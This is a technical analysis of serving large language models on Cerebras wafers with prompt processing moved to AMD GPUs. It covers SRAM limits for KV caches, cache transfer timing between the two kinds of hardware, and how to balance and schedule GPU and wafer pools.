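The linear layers add little to memory use. Each layer keeps a fixed-size state of about 3 MB per request, if Cerebras stores it at 16 bits. For 190 requests, a wafer with two linear layers needs 1.2 GB for this state, well within the 12 GB it has left.

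The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the operator has a fixed budget of about 48 million tokens to divide among users.

| Average tokens per request | Cache per full-attention layer | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 37 MB | about 760 |
| 128,000 | 74 MB | about 380 |
| 256,000 | 147 MB | about 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 576 MB | about 48 |

At Kimi K3's full context window of a million tokens, the limit falls below the 59 requests needed to keep every wafer busy. Some wafers would then sit idle because other wafers had run out of memory.

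Using fewer wafers would make the shortage worse. If Cerebras simply placed the layers in order, two per wafer, the model would fit on 47 wafers, but most full-attention layers would share a wafer with a linear one. That would leave 12 GB for caches instead of 28, enough for only about 80 requests of 256,000 tokens. The extra 12 wafers increase the cost by a quarter and more than double the number of users.

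Beyond this point, adding wafers is a less efficient way to serve more users. Each full-attention layer already has its own wafer, and Cerebras avoids splitting layers, so serving another 190 requests would require a second copy of the model on another 59 wafers.

A Helios rack would have far more room, with about 29 TB left after storing Kimi K3's weights. One request's cache takes up 3.5 GB across the 24 layers, so more than 8,000 requests would fit, although the rack would generate each answer much more slowly. According to Owen (2026), in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips*, Cerebras prefers to compare machines by throughput per megawatt at the same output speed. The company argues that the number of simultaneous requests is the wrong basis for comparison. Its preferred measure is a reasonable way to choose between machines, but an operator still has to know how many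 requests will fit.

### Long contexts in practice

The limited memory has already affected what Cerebras offers. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues reported that its public services accepted at most 128,000 tokens and the company planned its capacity around an average request of 64,000. They thought that average was too low because a service with a short limit never receives long requests. Their own sample of about 432,000 requests from coding tools had a median length of 96,300 tokens, with nearly half over 128,000. If both figures are right, few requests fell between those two lengths. Coding agents send unusually long prompts, so the sample probably overstates the needs of an ordinary chat service.

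Xie and colleagues later estimated the hardware needed for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. They put the minimum at about 20 Cerebras systems, which is close to what the weights alone require at 4 bits. Supporting 256 requests at once would take about 40 systems, cost more than $20 million and draw 1 megawatt. The caches for those requests therefore need about as much SRAM as the model. To reduce this cost, they expected OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens of context instead of the model's full million.

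Each CS-3 comes with a separate server with 6 TB of ordinary memory, which can store a conversation's cache while the user is reading or typing. This memory can't replace SRAM during generation, because each new token requires the whole cache. Loading 147 MB onto a CS-3 wafer at 150 gigabytes per second takes about a millisecond, so doing that in 24 layers for every token would limit a single user to about 40 tokens per second. Other users would have to share the same connections.

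### What moving prefill to GPUs frees

Sending prompts to AMD's GPUs only partly reduces the memory needed on the wafers. The wafers still need a full copy of the weights, because decode uses the same model as prefill. The GPUs need a copy too, so the split service stores the model twice.

The prompt's cache is also stored on the wafers, because decode needs it for every token. A 256,000-token prompt therefore takes up the same 147 MB per layer during decode, whichever machine processed it.

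Reading the prompt elsewhere frees the wafer memory that the cache would occupy during the reading. Suppose the wafers would take 0.5 seconds to read a prompt and 0.3 seconds to write a 300-token answer. The cache grows steadily during the reading, so it averages half its final size and uses as much memory over time as a full-size cache held for 0.25 seconds. The cache's total memory use over time would therefore fall by 0.25 out of 0.55, or 45%. For a 3,000-token answer, which takes 3 seconds to write, the saving is only 8%.

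The split also frees working memory on the wafers. During prefill, a wafer holds activations for many tokens of a prompt at once. For 30,000 tokens of Kimi K3, the activations passed between layers would take about 430 MB, though processing the prompt in pieces can reduce this. During decode, the wafer holds activations for only one token per request.

Moving prefill off the wafers mainly frees time, and using that time requires memory. To produce five times as many tokens per second at the same speed per user, the wafers have to generate five times as many answers at once, each with its own cache. If some SRAM was empty because the wafers were busy processing prompts, the operator can fill it with these caches. If caches already filled the SRAM, moving prefill helps only as much as the calculation above allows.

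The choice of model therefore matters in the November result. Talpade reports a fivefold gain on GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights need only three wafers even at one byte per parameter. A service running Kimi K3 with very long prompts could reach its limit of 190 requests well before achieving a fivefold gain, however many GPUs the operator added.

### What the CS-4 changes

Cerebras introduced the CS-4 in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*, its WSE-3 Turbo runs at about 2.8 gigahertz, double the previous clock speed, with the same core count, transistor count and manufacturing process. A CS-4 is a rack with three wafers, while a CS-3 has one, so the 59 wafers for Kimi K3 would require 59 CS-3 systems or 20 CS-4s.

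| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Connection off each wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 3 through switches, 2 over direct links |
| Power per wafer | 23–25 kW | about 42–45 kW |
| Wafers per rack | 2 | 3 |

Xie and colleagues call the unchanged memory the main drawback of reusing the chip. Kimi K3 would need 59 wafers of either kind, and the same number of requests would fit at once. But if the CS-4 generates each answer twice as fast, each request occupies SRAM for half as long, so the same memory can serve twice as many requests per hour. The analysts expect the cost per wafer to be similar, so the operator gets more output for the money. Power rises almost as much as speed, and twenty CS-4 racks would draw about 2.6 megawatts.

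Shorter delays between wafers matter more as models grow. Cerebras advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, 50 trillion weights take up 25,000 GB and need at least 569 wafers. At 2 microseconds per crossing, one pass through those wafers takes 1.14 milliseconds, which limits the speed to about 880 tokens per second even if the wafers compute instantly. To reach 1,000, Cerebras would have to use fewer bits per weight or produce more than one token per pass. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens per pass by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them together.

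The CS-4 also has a new input and output module. Two of these modules sit at the edges of each wafer and translate its proprietary signals into standard Ethernet. They are programmable, and Cerebras can replace them in the field when networking standards change, without redesigning the rest of the machine. StorageReview lists two connection modes: direct links between wafers, and a standard form of RDMA over Ethernet for connecting other companies' accelerators. An AMD system would use the second mode.

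Xie and colleagues see the module as a possible way around the memory limit. In attention–feed-forward disaggregation, which Cerebras says it supports, GPUs would keep the KV cache and compute attention, while the wafers would handle the rest of each layer. This would remove the limit of 190 requests, but every token would have to travel to the GPUs and back for each full-attention layer. In Kimi K3, that is 48 trips, or about 144 microseconds at 3 microseconds each. An MI455X would also need about 6 microseconds per layer to read one request's 147 MB cache, which adds another 150 microseconds. The total is around 0.3 milliseconds per token for a GPU that serves a single request. If ten requests shared the GPU, reading their caches would alone take 1.5 milliseconds, and each user would get fewer than 700 tokens per second. Cerebras's production service with AMD keeps attention on the wafers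 during decode, so it still needs room in SRAM for every cache.

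## Moving the prompt's state from GPUs to wafers

The prompt's KV cache crosses a network in the middle of every request. Zheng wrote in her QCon San Francisco abstract that the interconnect "quickly becomes the most critical part of the system".

### From GPU memory to wafer memory

The handoff can start before the GPUs finish the prompt. The GPUs process the model's layers in order, and later layers don't change the keys and values from earlier ones. So software can send layer 1's cache to the wafers while the GPUs work on layer 2.

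The copy usually needs some rearranging, because two companies' chips may store the same numbers at different precision and in a different order. *HAWK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved caches from NVIDIA A100 GPUs to Tenstorrent accelerators. Its software partly reorders the cache on the GPU, grouping the numbers that belong in the same memory channel of the receiving card. The card has a separate buffer for each channel, so the numbers arrive where the decode software reads them.

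The route also affects transfer speed. The simplest way to connect two unlike machines is to copy the cache into the first server's ordinary memory, send it, and copy it again at the other end. With RDMA, the network card reads the GPU's memory directly. Park and colleagues found that sending 2,560 MB directly between different makes of chip was 25 times as fast as a simple version of the indirect method. It took almost exactly as long as RDMA between two GPUs, so transfers between different makes don't have to be slow.

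The last step is more complicated on a wafer because the 44 GB of SRAM is spread over what StorageReview lists as 900,000 cores, or about 49 kilobytes each. Each layer's cache has to reach the wafer that runs that layer, enter at its edge, and spread to the cores that will use it.

### KV Portal and the link to AMD's GPUs

Cerebras's software for the handoff is called KV Portal. Talpade describes it as an interface that transfers intermediate model state, including KV caches, between the prefill and decode engines over RDMA. This description covers more than keys and values, as a model like Kimi K3 requires, because the fixed-size state of its linear-attention layers must also be transferred.

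The prefill engine can be open-source software such as vLLM or SGLang, but KV Portal and the decode engine always come from Cerebras. Partners who want to keep their own serving software can use a decode-only development kit. It includes a mock decode engine, presumably for testing the handoff without a wafer. Cerebras had little choice but to write its own transfer software. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026), a study of GPUs paired with Groq chips, found no standard mechanism for moving caches efficiently between GPUs and other kinds of accelerator.

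As of July, AMD and Cerebras had not explained how they would connect their systems, as Tom's Hardware and eWeek both pointed out. The Amazon partnership had a named link from the start, Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter. Talpade's November account partly explains the connection with AMD. Cerebras's reference design puts the GPUs and the CS-3 systems in one network, and KV Portal moves the cache between them. The production service with AMD presumably works the same way.

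That network is probably Ethernet, which the wafers already use for outside connections. In the NVIDIA version, KV Portal runs on the GPUs and uses RDMA over Ethernet, according to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026). Talpade doesn't give the link speed or the number of links per GPU for AMD hardware. The only known limit is the wafer's own connection, which Xie and colleagues put at 1.2 terabits per second on a CS-3 and 2.4 on a CS-4.

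### How long the transfer takes

Consider a model with 61 layers and compressed attention that stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, each token needs:

61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes

A prompt of 32,768 tokens produces a cache of 2.3 GB. A 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so the transfer takes 46 milliseconds.

These dimensions match the published configurations of DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which both list 61 layers, with 512 compressed numbers per token and another 64 that encode its position. AMD and Cerebras based their July projection on Kimi K2.6, a later version that presumably has a cache of the same size.

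| Prompt length | Cache size | At 100 Gb/s | At 400 Gb/s | At 1,200 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 0.58 GB | 46 ms | 12 ms | 4 ms |
| 32,768 tokens | 2.3 GB | 184 ms | 46 ms | 15 ms |
| 131,072 tokens | 9.2 GB | 737 ms | 184 ms | 61 ms |
| 262,144 tokens | 18.4 GB | 1,474 ms | 368 ms | 123 ms |

The last column uses the full connection of one CS-3. Real links are slightly slower than their nominal speed. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HBM Is Not All You Need*, measured 92.3 gigabits per second on a 100-gigabit link.

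The model's design can affect transfer time as much as the link does. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model without this compression, produces about 2 GB of state for only 8,000 tokens, according to Wei and colleagues. In Kimi K3, only 24 layers have a cache that grows with the prompt. A 32,768-token prompt produces about 0.45 GB of cache at 8 bits per number, plus 0.2 GB of fixed-size state. Sending both takes 13 milliseconds at 400 gigabits per second.

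The wafers can receive data faster than the table indicates, because each one receives only the cache for its own layers. With three layers per wafer, that is 113 MB for the 32,768-token prompt, which takes less than a millisecond over a CS-3's connection. The tighter limit is probably the number of network ports available to the GPUs that processed the prompt.

The wafer's connection also carries the activations for answers already in progress. These packets are tiny and need to cross in microseconds. If one had to wait behind 113 MB of cache, the user's next token would arrive about 0.75 milliseconds late. At 1,000 tokens per second, that would nearly double the time for that token. An operator would want the network to give activations priority.

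For a busy service, the average flow matters more than any one transfer. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) measures this flow by dividing the size of the cache by the time prefill takes. An MI455X running at a quarter of its 8-bit peak could process about 79,000 tokens per second of a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, ignoring the comparisons between tokens. At 70,272 bytes of cache per token, it would produce 44 gigabits per second. One 400-gigabit link per GPU would be more than enough, but a full Helios rack would produce 3.2 terabits per second, enough to fill eight such links.

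### Sending layers while the GPUs are still working

Most of the transfer can happen during prefill. Suppose the GPUs take 200 milliseconds to process the 32,768-token prompt, which is about what two MI455Xs would need at a quarter of their peak. Each of the 61 layers then takes 3.3 milliseconds to compute, and its cache takes 0.75 milliseconds to send at 400 gigabits per second. When the GPUs finish the last layer, only that layer's cache is left to send, so the transfer adds 0.75 milliseconds to the wait instead of 46.

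*PCR* (2026) gives the same rule for loading stored caches into a GPU: the visible delay shrinks to about one layer's transfer, provided each layer takes less time to transfer than to compute. On a slower link, finished layers pile up waiting to be sent, and *Lynx* (2026) warns that this can cancel the benefit of splitting the work. If all layers are equal, the full cache arrives after:

max(T + C/n, C + T/n)

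Here T is the prefill time, C is the time to send the whole cache, and n is the number of layers.

| Link speed | Transfer alone | Prefill, then transfer | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 46 ms | 246 ms | 201 ms |
| 100 Gb/s | 184 ms | 384 ms | 203 ms |
| 50 Gb/s | 368 ms | 568 ms | 372 ms |

When the GPUs send the state layer by layer, a 100-gigabit link is nearly as good as a 400-gigabit one for a single request. At 50 gigabits, the transfer takes longer than prefill, and the user waits the extra time.

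Wei and colleagues measured a milder case, sending caches from Tenstorrent cards to an NVIDIA A100. Each transfer took 1.5 to 49 milliseconds, compared with about 0.9 seconds for prefill, so overlapping the two saved little for a single request. It helped mainly under steady load, when the cards could start the next prompt while still sending the previous cache.

Prefill produces the first token of the answer as well as the prompt's state. If the software sends that token to the user straight from the GPUs, the user sees the transfer delay as a pause before the second token rather than a longer wait for the first.

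### MORI-IO, AMD's open-source equivalent

AMD has published software that does the same job between its own GPUs. MORI-IO is a connector for vLLM that moves caches by RDMA, and vLLM documents it in much more detail than Cerebras has given for KV Portal. It has two modes:

- In write mode, the default, a proxy sends the request to both groups of GPUs at once. The prefill GPUs push each layer's cache into memory that the decode GPUs have already reserved.
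- In read mode, the proxy waits for prefill to finish and then tells the decode GPUs where to find the cache. They pull it across before they start generating.

In either mode, the two sides exchange memory addresses, block sizes and layout details once, before their first transfer, and reuse the connection after that.

The engineers from AMD and Embedded LLM tested both modes on eight MI300X GPUs running Qwen3-235B, with 2,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. They sent 100 requests at eight per second. A request passed if the first token arrived within a second and later tokens were less than 50 milliseconds apart.

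| Configuration | Requests that passed |
|---|---|
| Eight GPUs together, both stages | 26 |
| Two groups of four, both stages in each | 30 |
| Four for prefill and four for decode, read mode | 70 |
| Four for prefill and four for decode, write mode | 73 |

The published 2.5-fold gain compares write mode with the two mixed groups, though 73 divided by 30 is closer to 2.4. Splitting the stages changed why requests failed. On the mixed GPUs, many gaps between tokens were around 150 milliseconds because new prompts interrupted answers in progress. After the split, the gaps stayed within the limit, and requests failed because their first tokens took over a second. In write mode, every request passed at rates up to about 5.5 per second, but only 46% passed at 10 per second.

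Read mode should delay the first token only by the time needed to send a message through the proxy and complete a transfer that no longer overlaps with prefill. The small difference between 70 and 73 fits this. The engineers say the delay is at least one full prefill pass, but that seems too pessimistic, since the GPUs have to process the prompt in either mode.

Write mode also works less well for long prompts, which servers often process in chunks, because MORI-IO doesn't start sending the cache until the last chunk. If the 200-millisecond prompt is split into four equal chunks, the transfer can overlap with only the last 50 milliseconds of processing. That is just enough time at 400 gigabits per second, but at 100 gigabits per second the cache would arrive after 335 milliseconds instead of 203.

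Reserving memory on a wafer in advance would undo much of the benefit of moving prefill to GPUs. In the earlier example of a 300-token answer, the move cut the cache's use of SRAM over time by 45%, but the reduction would be only 9% if the wafers had to reserve the full space during a 0.2-second prefill on the GPUs. Cerebras could avoid this by collecting the cache in the ordinary memory of the servers beside the wafers and loading it when prefill ends. Loading would take under a millisecond because all the wafers would load their own layers at the same time.

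The MORI-IO test was also easier than the handoff to a wafer because all eight GPUs sat in one server and were identical, so the cache needed no conversion. AMD's software documentation page *PD disaggregation* says that a split within one server "just works" but that transfers between servers need care. For example, a transfer fails unless both sides use matching network devices.

### Reusing the cache in an agent session

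A coding agent calls the model many times in one session. It reads a file or runs a test, then sends the result back with the whole history, so most of each prompt repeats the previous one.

A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so the service can reuse the cache only up to the first difference between the old prompt and the new one. Fixed instructions, tool descriptions and earlier turns usually stay the same, so their cache entries can be reused. If the agent shortens an early message to save space, the service must rerun prefill from the edit onward. Linear-attention layers are more restrictive, because the service can resume only from a point where it saved a copy of their fixed-size state.

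Suppose a session starts with a 30,000-token prompt, and each of nine further calls adds the previous 300-token answer and 1,700 tokens of tool output. Over the ten calls, the GPUs process 390,000 tokens without reuse and 48,000 with it.

To get this saving, the GPUs need access to the old cache while the agent runs its tools. Operators often move idle caches out of GPU memory to cheaper storage. Moonshot AI's serving system pools the ordinary memory and solid-state drives of its GPU servers (IETF slides, *Mooncake*). *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pool at Alibaba Cloud that cut the time to first token by up to 80%. *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* (Singh, 2026) reports a drop in that time from 60 seconds to 10, and 5.8 times the throughput, in tests on NVIDIA H100s. These systems use GPUs for decode, but the saving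 in prefill should also apply to AMD's half of the split service.

The previous answer's keys and values exist only on the wafers, but they don't have to return to the GPUs. The service can pass the answer back as text, and the GPUs can process its 300 tokens along with the tool output. Those 300 tokens take about 2 milliseconds on the two MI455Xs from the example. Sending the 21 MB cache back would take 0.4 milliseconds at 400 gigabits per second, but would also require a conversion in the opposite direction. That might be worthwhile for an answer of 10,000 tokens, which the GPUs would need 64 milliseconds to process. Talpade describes KV Portal as moving state "between" the two engines but never mentions moving it from the wafers to the GPUs.

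Whether the wafer side keeps the cache between calls matters more. If it discards the cache after each answer, the GPUs have to resend the whole history on every call, a total of 27 GB over the session. If it keeps a copy in the servers' memory, the GPUs have to send only the first prompt and the new tool output, about 3.2 GB, but the service would then have to route each session back to the same wafers. In the NVIDIA partnership, NVIDIA's Dynamo software handles this kind of cache-aware routing. Talpade mentions a framework that routes requests but doesn't say whether it takes stored caches into account.

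The MORI-IO results don't cover reuse between requests, because the connector required the engineers to turn it off. Wei and colleagues also turned it off, so an operator planning for agents would need to run a separate test.

### When the handoff goes wrong

Mismatched number formats can slow the handoff or corrupt the cache. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the Tenstorrent cards produced 8-bit numbers in blocks that share an exponent, while the A100 needed 16-bit numbers in a different order. Converting before the transfer would have doubled the data to send. Converting on arrival with simple code took 72 milliseconds per request. The team instead sent the raw 8-bit data and converted it during the attention calculation, which took about 1.5 milliseconds.

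AMD's own GPUs don't all use the same 8-bit floating-point format. In the MI300X's variant, a given pattern of bits stands for half its value in the standard version, which newer Instinct GPUs support. If the receiving software assumed the wrong variant, the model would keep running with the wrong keys and values. Cerebras's software therefore has to account for the GPU's generation as well as its maker.

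GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) notes that a congested link or a busy group of decode machines can reduce the improvement in latency. If eight prompts share one 400-gigabit link, each gets 50 gigabits per second, and the 32,768-token cache arrives after 372 milliseconds instead of 201. Sending the cache layer by layer hides moderate congestion completely, so a service could show no slowdown until traffic passes a threshold and then slow down quickly. *NetKV* (2026) proposes choosing the decode machine for each request partly based on current network conditions.

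Whether a slow transfer cancels the benefit depends on what the split is compared with. The split doesn't speed up decode relative to a wafer-only configuration, so a user gains only if prefill on the GPUs plus the visible part of the transfer takes less time than prefill on the wafers. If prefill would take 500 milliseconds on the wafers and 200 on the GPUs, the visible part of the transfer can take up to 300 milliseconds before the user waits longer. In the example, only the 50-gigabit link without overlap exceeds that. Even then, the operator may gain throughput.

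The break-even point comes much sooner when the comparison is with GPUs alone. A wafer generating 1,000 tokens per second saves 9 milliseconds per token over GPUs generating 100, so it makes up for a 46-millisecond transfer after six tokens. Even the slowest transfer in the first table, at nearly 1.5 seconds, is made up for after 164 tokens.

If the network is still too slow, an operator can send less data. *ReKV* (Dong, 2026) compressed the cache for some layers to 8 bits and had the decode machine recompute the rest while the data was in transit. In a synthetic test between H100 servers with 8,000-token prompts, this made the handoff 2.4 to 3.7 times as fast as sending everything at 16 bits. The best mix depended on prompt length and link speed. For a wafer, compression looks more useful than recomputation, which would use wafer time that the split is meant to free.

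Another option is to send only the parts of the cache that the model is likely to need, as *SmartGen* (2026) proposes. This would save SRAM as well as bandwidth. But *OasisKV* (2026) points out that any part left on the prefill side has to cross the network during decode if it becomes relevant. On a CS-3, a round trip takes at least 10 microseconds. If all 61 layers had to wait for such a fetch on every token, the trips alone would limit the user to about 1,600 tokens per second.

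## Setting the ratio of GPUs to wafers and running them as one service

Once the network can deliver caches in time, the operator has to decide how many GPUs to buy for each wafer. Nancy Zheng said at QCon SF that this ratio is one of the design questions in mixed hardware. Too few GPUs leave the wafers waiting for prompts, and too many leave GPUs idle.

### The balance condition

The two pools are balanced when they can handle the same number of requests per second:

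G × p ÷ U = D × a ÷ A

On the left, G is the number of GPUs, p is the number of prompt tokens each GPU processes per second, and U is the average number of uncached prompt tokens per request. On the right, D is the number of decode machines, a is the number of answer tokens each machine generates per second across all its users, and A is the average length of an answer. U excludes tokens whose cache entries the service can reuse, since they need no new prefill.

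Chieng's method spreads a single copy of a large model across many wafers, so one "decode machine" consists of many wafers. Engineers call the copy and its hardware a replica. The trillion-parameter model needs 20 wafers per replica.

Suppose a replica generates 100 answers at once at 1,000 tokens per second each, or 100,000 tokens per second in total, and one MI455X processes 80,000 prompt tokens per second. Both rates are illustrative. The coding agent described earlier makes ten calls per session, in which the GPUs process 48,000 uncached tokens and the wafers generate 3,000. A reasoning task, by comparison, might have a 500-token maths problem and 10,000 tokens of working.

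| | Coding agent | Reasoning task |
|---|---|---|
| Uncached prompt tokens per request | 4,800 | 500 |
| Answer tokens per request | 300 | 10,000 |
| Requests per second per replica | 333 | 10 |
| GPUs needed per replica | 20 | 0.06 |

For the agent, one 72-GPU Helios rack could supply 3.6 replicas, or 72 wafers. For the reasoning task, a single GPU has enough arithmetic capacity for 16 replicas, or 320 wafers. The right ratio therefore differs by a factor of 320 between the two. (In practice the reasoning service needs at least two GPUs, because the model's 500 GB of weights don't fit in one.)

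If the operator fixes the ratio and the traffic changes, one pool goes idle:

| GPUs per replica | Traffic | Requests per second | GPUs busy | Wafers busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Agent | 333 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | Agent, no cache reuse | 41 | 100% | 12% |
| 20 | Reasoning | 10 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 2 | Agent | 33 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | Reasoning | 10 | 3% | 100% |

The ratio depends strongly on cache reuse. Without reuse (second row), each call needs 39,000 tokens of prefill instead of 4,800, and the operator would need 163 GPUs per replica to keep the wafers busy.

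A few long answers also change the ratio substantially. If one request in 20 is the reasoning task and the rest are agent calls, the average answer grows from 300 tokens to 785, while the average prompt length hardly changes. The right number of GPUs falls from 20 to about seven.

The rates p and a also depend on the traffic. Very long prompts slow prefill because each token must be compared with more earlier tokens, and short contexts let more answers fit in SRAM at once. An operator should measure both rates on its own requests and leave some spare capacity in each pool, since queues grow quickly as a pool approaches full use.

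### How far real traffic moves the ratio

*Tropical* (2026) reports measurements for four identical workers, with 8,192-token prompts and 256-token answers. With three workers on prefill and one on decode, the prefill side could handle 3.0 requests per second and the decode side 1.6. With two on each, the figures were 2.0 and 3.5. The slower pool limits throughput, so the service handled 1.6 requests per second with the first split and 2.0 with the second. If workers could be divided, a prefill-to-decode split of about 2.5 to 1.5 would have reached 2.5 requests per second.

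Larger fleets can get closer to the ideal ratio, but the operator can add decode capacity only 20 wafers at a time for the trillion-parameter model and 59 at a time for Kimi K3. So it makes more sense to choose the number of replicas first and then match the number of GPUs to them.

Reasoning models have the opposite imbalance. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested small reasoning models with one prefill worker and one decode worker. Decode was the bottleneck, the prefill devices were largely idle, and the split performed worse than running both stages together.

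The ratio of prompt tokens to answer tokens varies widely across published traces. The production requests in *Towards Load-Aware Prefill Deflection for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) had a median of almost 70 prompt tokens per answer token. At the illustrative rates, that would require 87 GPUs per replica if none of the prompts were in the cache. A public trace of coding agents averaged about 12.5 uncached prompt tokens per answer token, which would require 16 GPUs per replica.

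The ratio varies widely around that average, according to *Crossflow*, a study from Meta (Xu, Ardestani and colleagues, 2026). Over 134 days of the coding trace, the ratio in a typical day's highest hour was 24.5 times that in its lowest. The time of day explained little of this variation, so an operator couldn't simply schedule around it. In Meta's own fleet, the minute-by-minute ratio for one use case peaked at 4.7 times its mean.

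Xu and colleagues express the balance condition as prefill's share of total capacity:

f = ρR ÷ (1 + ρR)

The share of capacity needed for prefill, f, depends on R, the number of uncached prompt tokens per answer token, and ρ, the hardware's decode speed divided by its prefill speed. If f varies between 20% and 32%, the operator needs 32% of the basic capacity for prefill and 80% for decode to cover both extremes. That adds up to 112%, so an amount equal to 12% of the basic capacity is always idle across the two. For four of Meta's use cases, leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end, the idle amount was between 10.8% and 17.5%.

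These measurements come from GPU fleets, where a machine can switch between prefill and decode. But Xie and colleagues point out that a buyer of mixed hardware fixes the ratio at purchase. Reasoning models have already raised the demand for decode, and agents' cache hits have since reduced the demand for prefill. Xie and colleagues doubt that one ratio will stay right for the five or more years that the machines last. The operator can still buy more GPUs later, but surplus wafers are harder to repurpose.

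### The serving software and who supplies it

Software has to make the two pools work as one service. Besides the decode-only kit, Talpade describes a full stack that Cerebras offers to data-centre partners who want to start quickly.

| Component | Job | Full stack | Decode-only kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference framework | Routes requests between pools; manages replicas' capacity and health | Cerebras | Partner |
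| Prefill engine | Runs the model on the prompt | vLLM, SGLang or similar, packaged by Cerebras | Partner |
| KV Portal | Transfers the cache | Cerebras | Cerebras |
| Decode engine | Generates the answer on the wafers | Cerebras | Cerebras |

In both versions, Cerebras supplies the CS systems and the reference design, while the prefill accelerators can come from either side. The kit also includes a sample integration with an open-source framework and prefill engine. Amazon Web Services, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute have early access to the product.

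The framework makes the decisions that the balance condition doesn't cover. It assigns each request to a group of GPUs and a replica, and it must stop sending work to a replica that has failed. A partner that takes the decode-only kit is responsible for all of this. Peddie reports that the NVIDIA version uses Dynamo, but Talpade doesn't name the framework behind the production service with AMD.

vLLM's read mode shows what a framework has to keep track of. The proxy limits the prefill engine to one output token, so that the engine stops as soon as prefill ends. While the cache is in transit, the decode scheduler skips that request and works on others. When the copy is complete, the decode side tells the prefill side to free the memory. If that last message never arrives, the GPUs keep holding a cache that nobody needs.

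Zheng's abstract lists the problems of running such a system, including routing, balancing capacity, handling failures and debugging. Her conference page has no slides, and Cerebras has published little about how it solves them, but other teams have worked on the same problems in GPU systems.

### Scheduling a request across both pools

A scheduling problem causes uneven delays. Some replicas are full while others have room, or time to first token jumps for sessions whose prompts should have been mostly cached.

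Sending each request to the least busy machine spreads the load, but an agent's next call takes the least work on the machines that already hold its cache, so the scheduler has to balance the two. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba in which the least-used decode machine in a group changed in 42% of consecutive five-minute windows. A session that always goes to the least busy machine will therefore keep moving, and its whole cache has to cross the network after each move.

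For the coding agent, the average cache is 2.7 GB. At 333 requests per second, resending it on every call would take 7.3 terabits per second, or 365 gigabits per second for each of the 20 GPUs, which would nearly fill a 400-gigabit link. If each session stays with one replica that keeps its cache, the average drops to about 42 gigabits per second per GPU.

Keeping a session on the same decode machine doesn't always work, because the machine may have discarded the cache to make room. In a modelled replay in *An Optical KV Cache Network*, the cache was still missing from decode memory for 7.6% of calls. According to the same paper, Dynamo ignores reusable prefixes when it chooses a decode machine. If that is also true of the version used with Cerebras, cache-aware routing in the NVIDIA partnership would save prefill work but not transfers to the wafers.

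Sending prompts to GPUs that already hold the relevant cache can improve performance substantially. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) reports a test of this cache-aware routing on four AMD MI300X GPUs running Llama 3.1 70B. It roughly tripled output and halved the time to first token compared with sending requests to each GPU in turn.

Xu and colleagues give each conversation a fixed "home" in each pool. Their scheduler goes by load and uses similarity between requests only to break ties. Compared with an ordinary fixed split, this placement alone changed output by −4.6% to +1.1%, so good placement can't make up for a pool that is too small.

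They also found that the scheduler needs to measure load in uncached tokens rather than requests, since one prompt may have 500 uncached tokens and the next 30,000. Their scheduler adds each prompt's uncached tokens to a running estimate of the queue as soon as the prompt arrives. When they turned this off and relied on periodic checks of the workers, throughput fell from 6.79 requests per second to 5.27, because bursts reached the workers before the scheduler detected them.

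### When the load shifts

If the GPUs can't keep up with incoming prompts, time to first token rises, but answers still stream at their usual speed. If the wafers can't keep up with generating answers, requests finish prefill and then wait for room in SRAM, and their caches accumulate in GPU memory. In both cases, the other pool has spare capacity.

In March, Cerebras described a service with a median delay of 500 milliseconds and a 95th percentile (the delay that one request in 20 exceeds) of 3 seconds. It attributed the gap to prefill holding up other work, and said that separating the stages eliminates the problem. Separation stops prompts from interrupting answers, but a prompt can still wait behind other prompts, so the gap can reappear if the GPU pool is too small.

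Moving machines between pools is a slow remedy. On NVIDIA GB300 servers, Xu and colleagues needed 11 minutes to bring up a new split for GPT-OSS-120B and 17.5 minutes for the larger GLM-5.2. Their test setup started workers one after another, so a production system might be faster. *FluidPD* (Ramesh, Fu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the restart by switching running workers between roles without reloading the model. For short bursts, it sends a limited amount of prefill to decode workers that have time to spare. It raised the share of requests that met their latency targets by up to 47.9 percentage points over the best fixed split.

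Switching roles works much less well between GPUs and wafers. If a GPU took over decode, its users would get perhaps 100 tokens per second from a service that sells 1,000. Assigning stages is mostly a scheduling problem when the hardware is identical, as *Demystifying the Design Space and Best Practices for Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2026) observes, but stages can't be reassigned freely when the hardware is mixed.

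Wafers can help process prompts, though, as they already do in wafer-only systems. GPU systems commonly have decode machines help with prompts. According to *Sangam* (2026), Dynamo can process a prompt on a decode worker when the prefill queue backs up, and the earlier Splitwise system keeps a mixed pool of machines that can change roles. *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar design, TokenScale, which also uses the rate at which tokens move through the system as an early sign that it needs more capacity.

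Crossflow has the most detailed controls. Each decode machine regularly publishes a short-lived offer listing how much computing time, cache space and transfer capacity it can spare. The scheduler accepts an offer only if the prefill queue is long and the decode machine would finish the prompt sooner. The machine processes the prompt in small pieces and pauses this work if its own answers start to slow.

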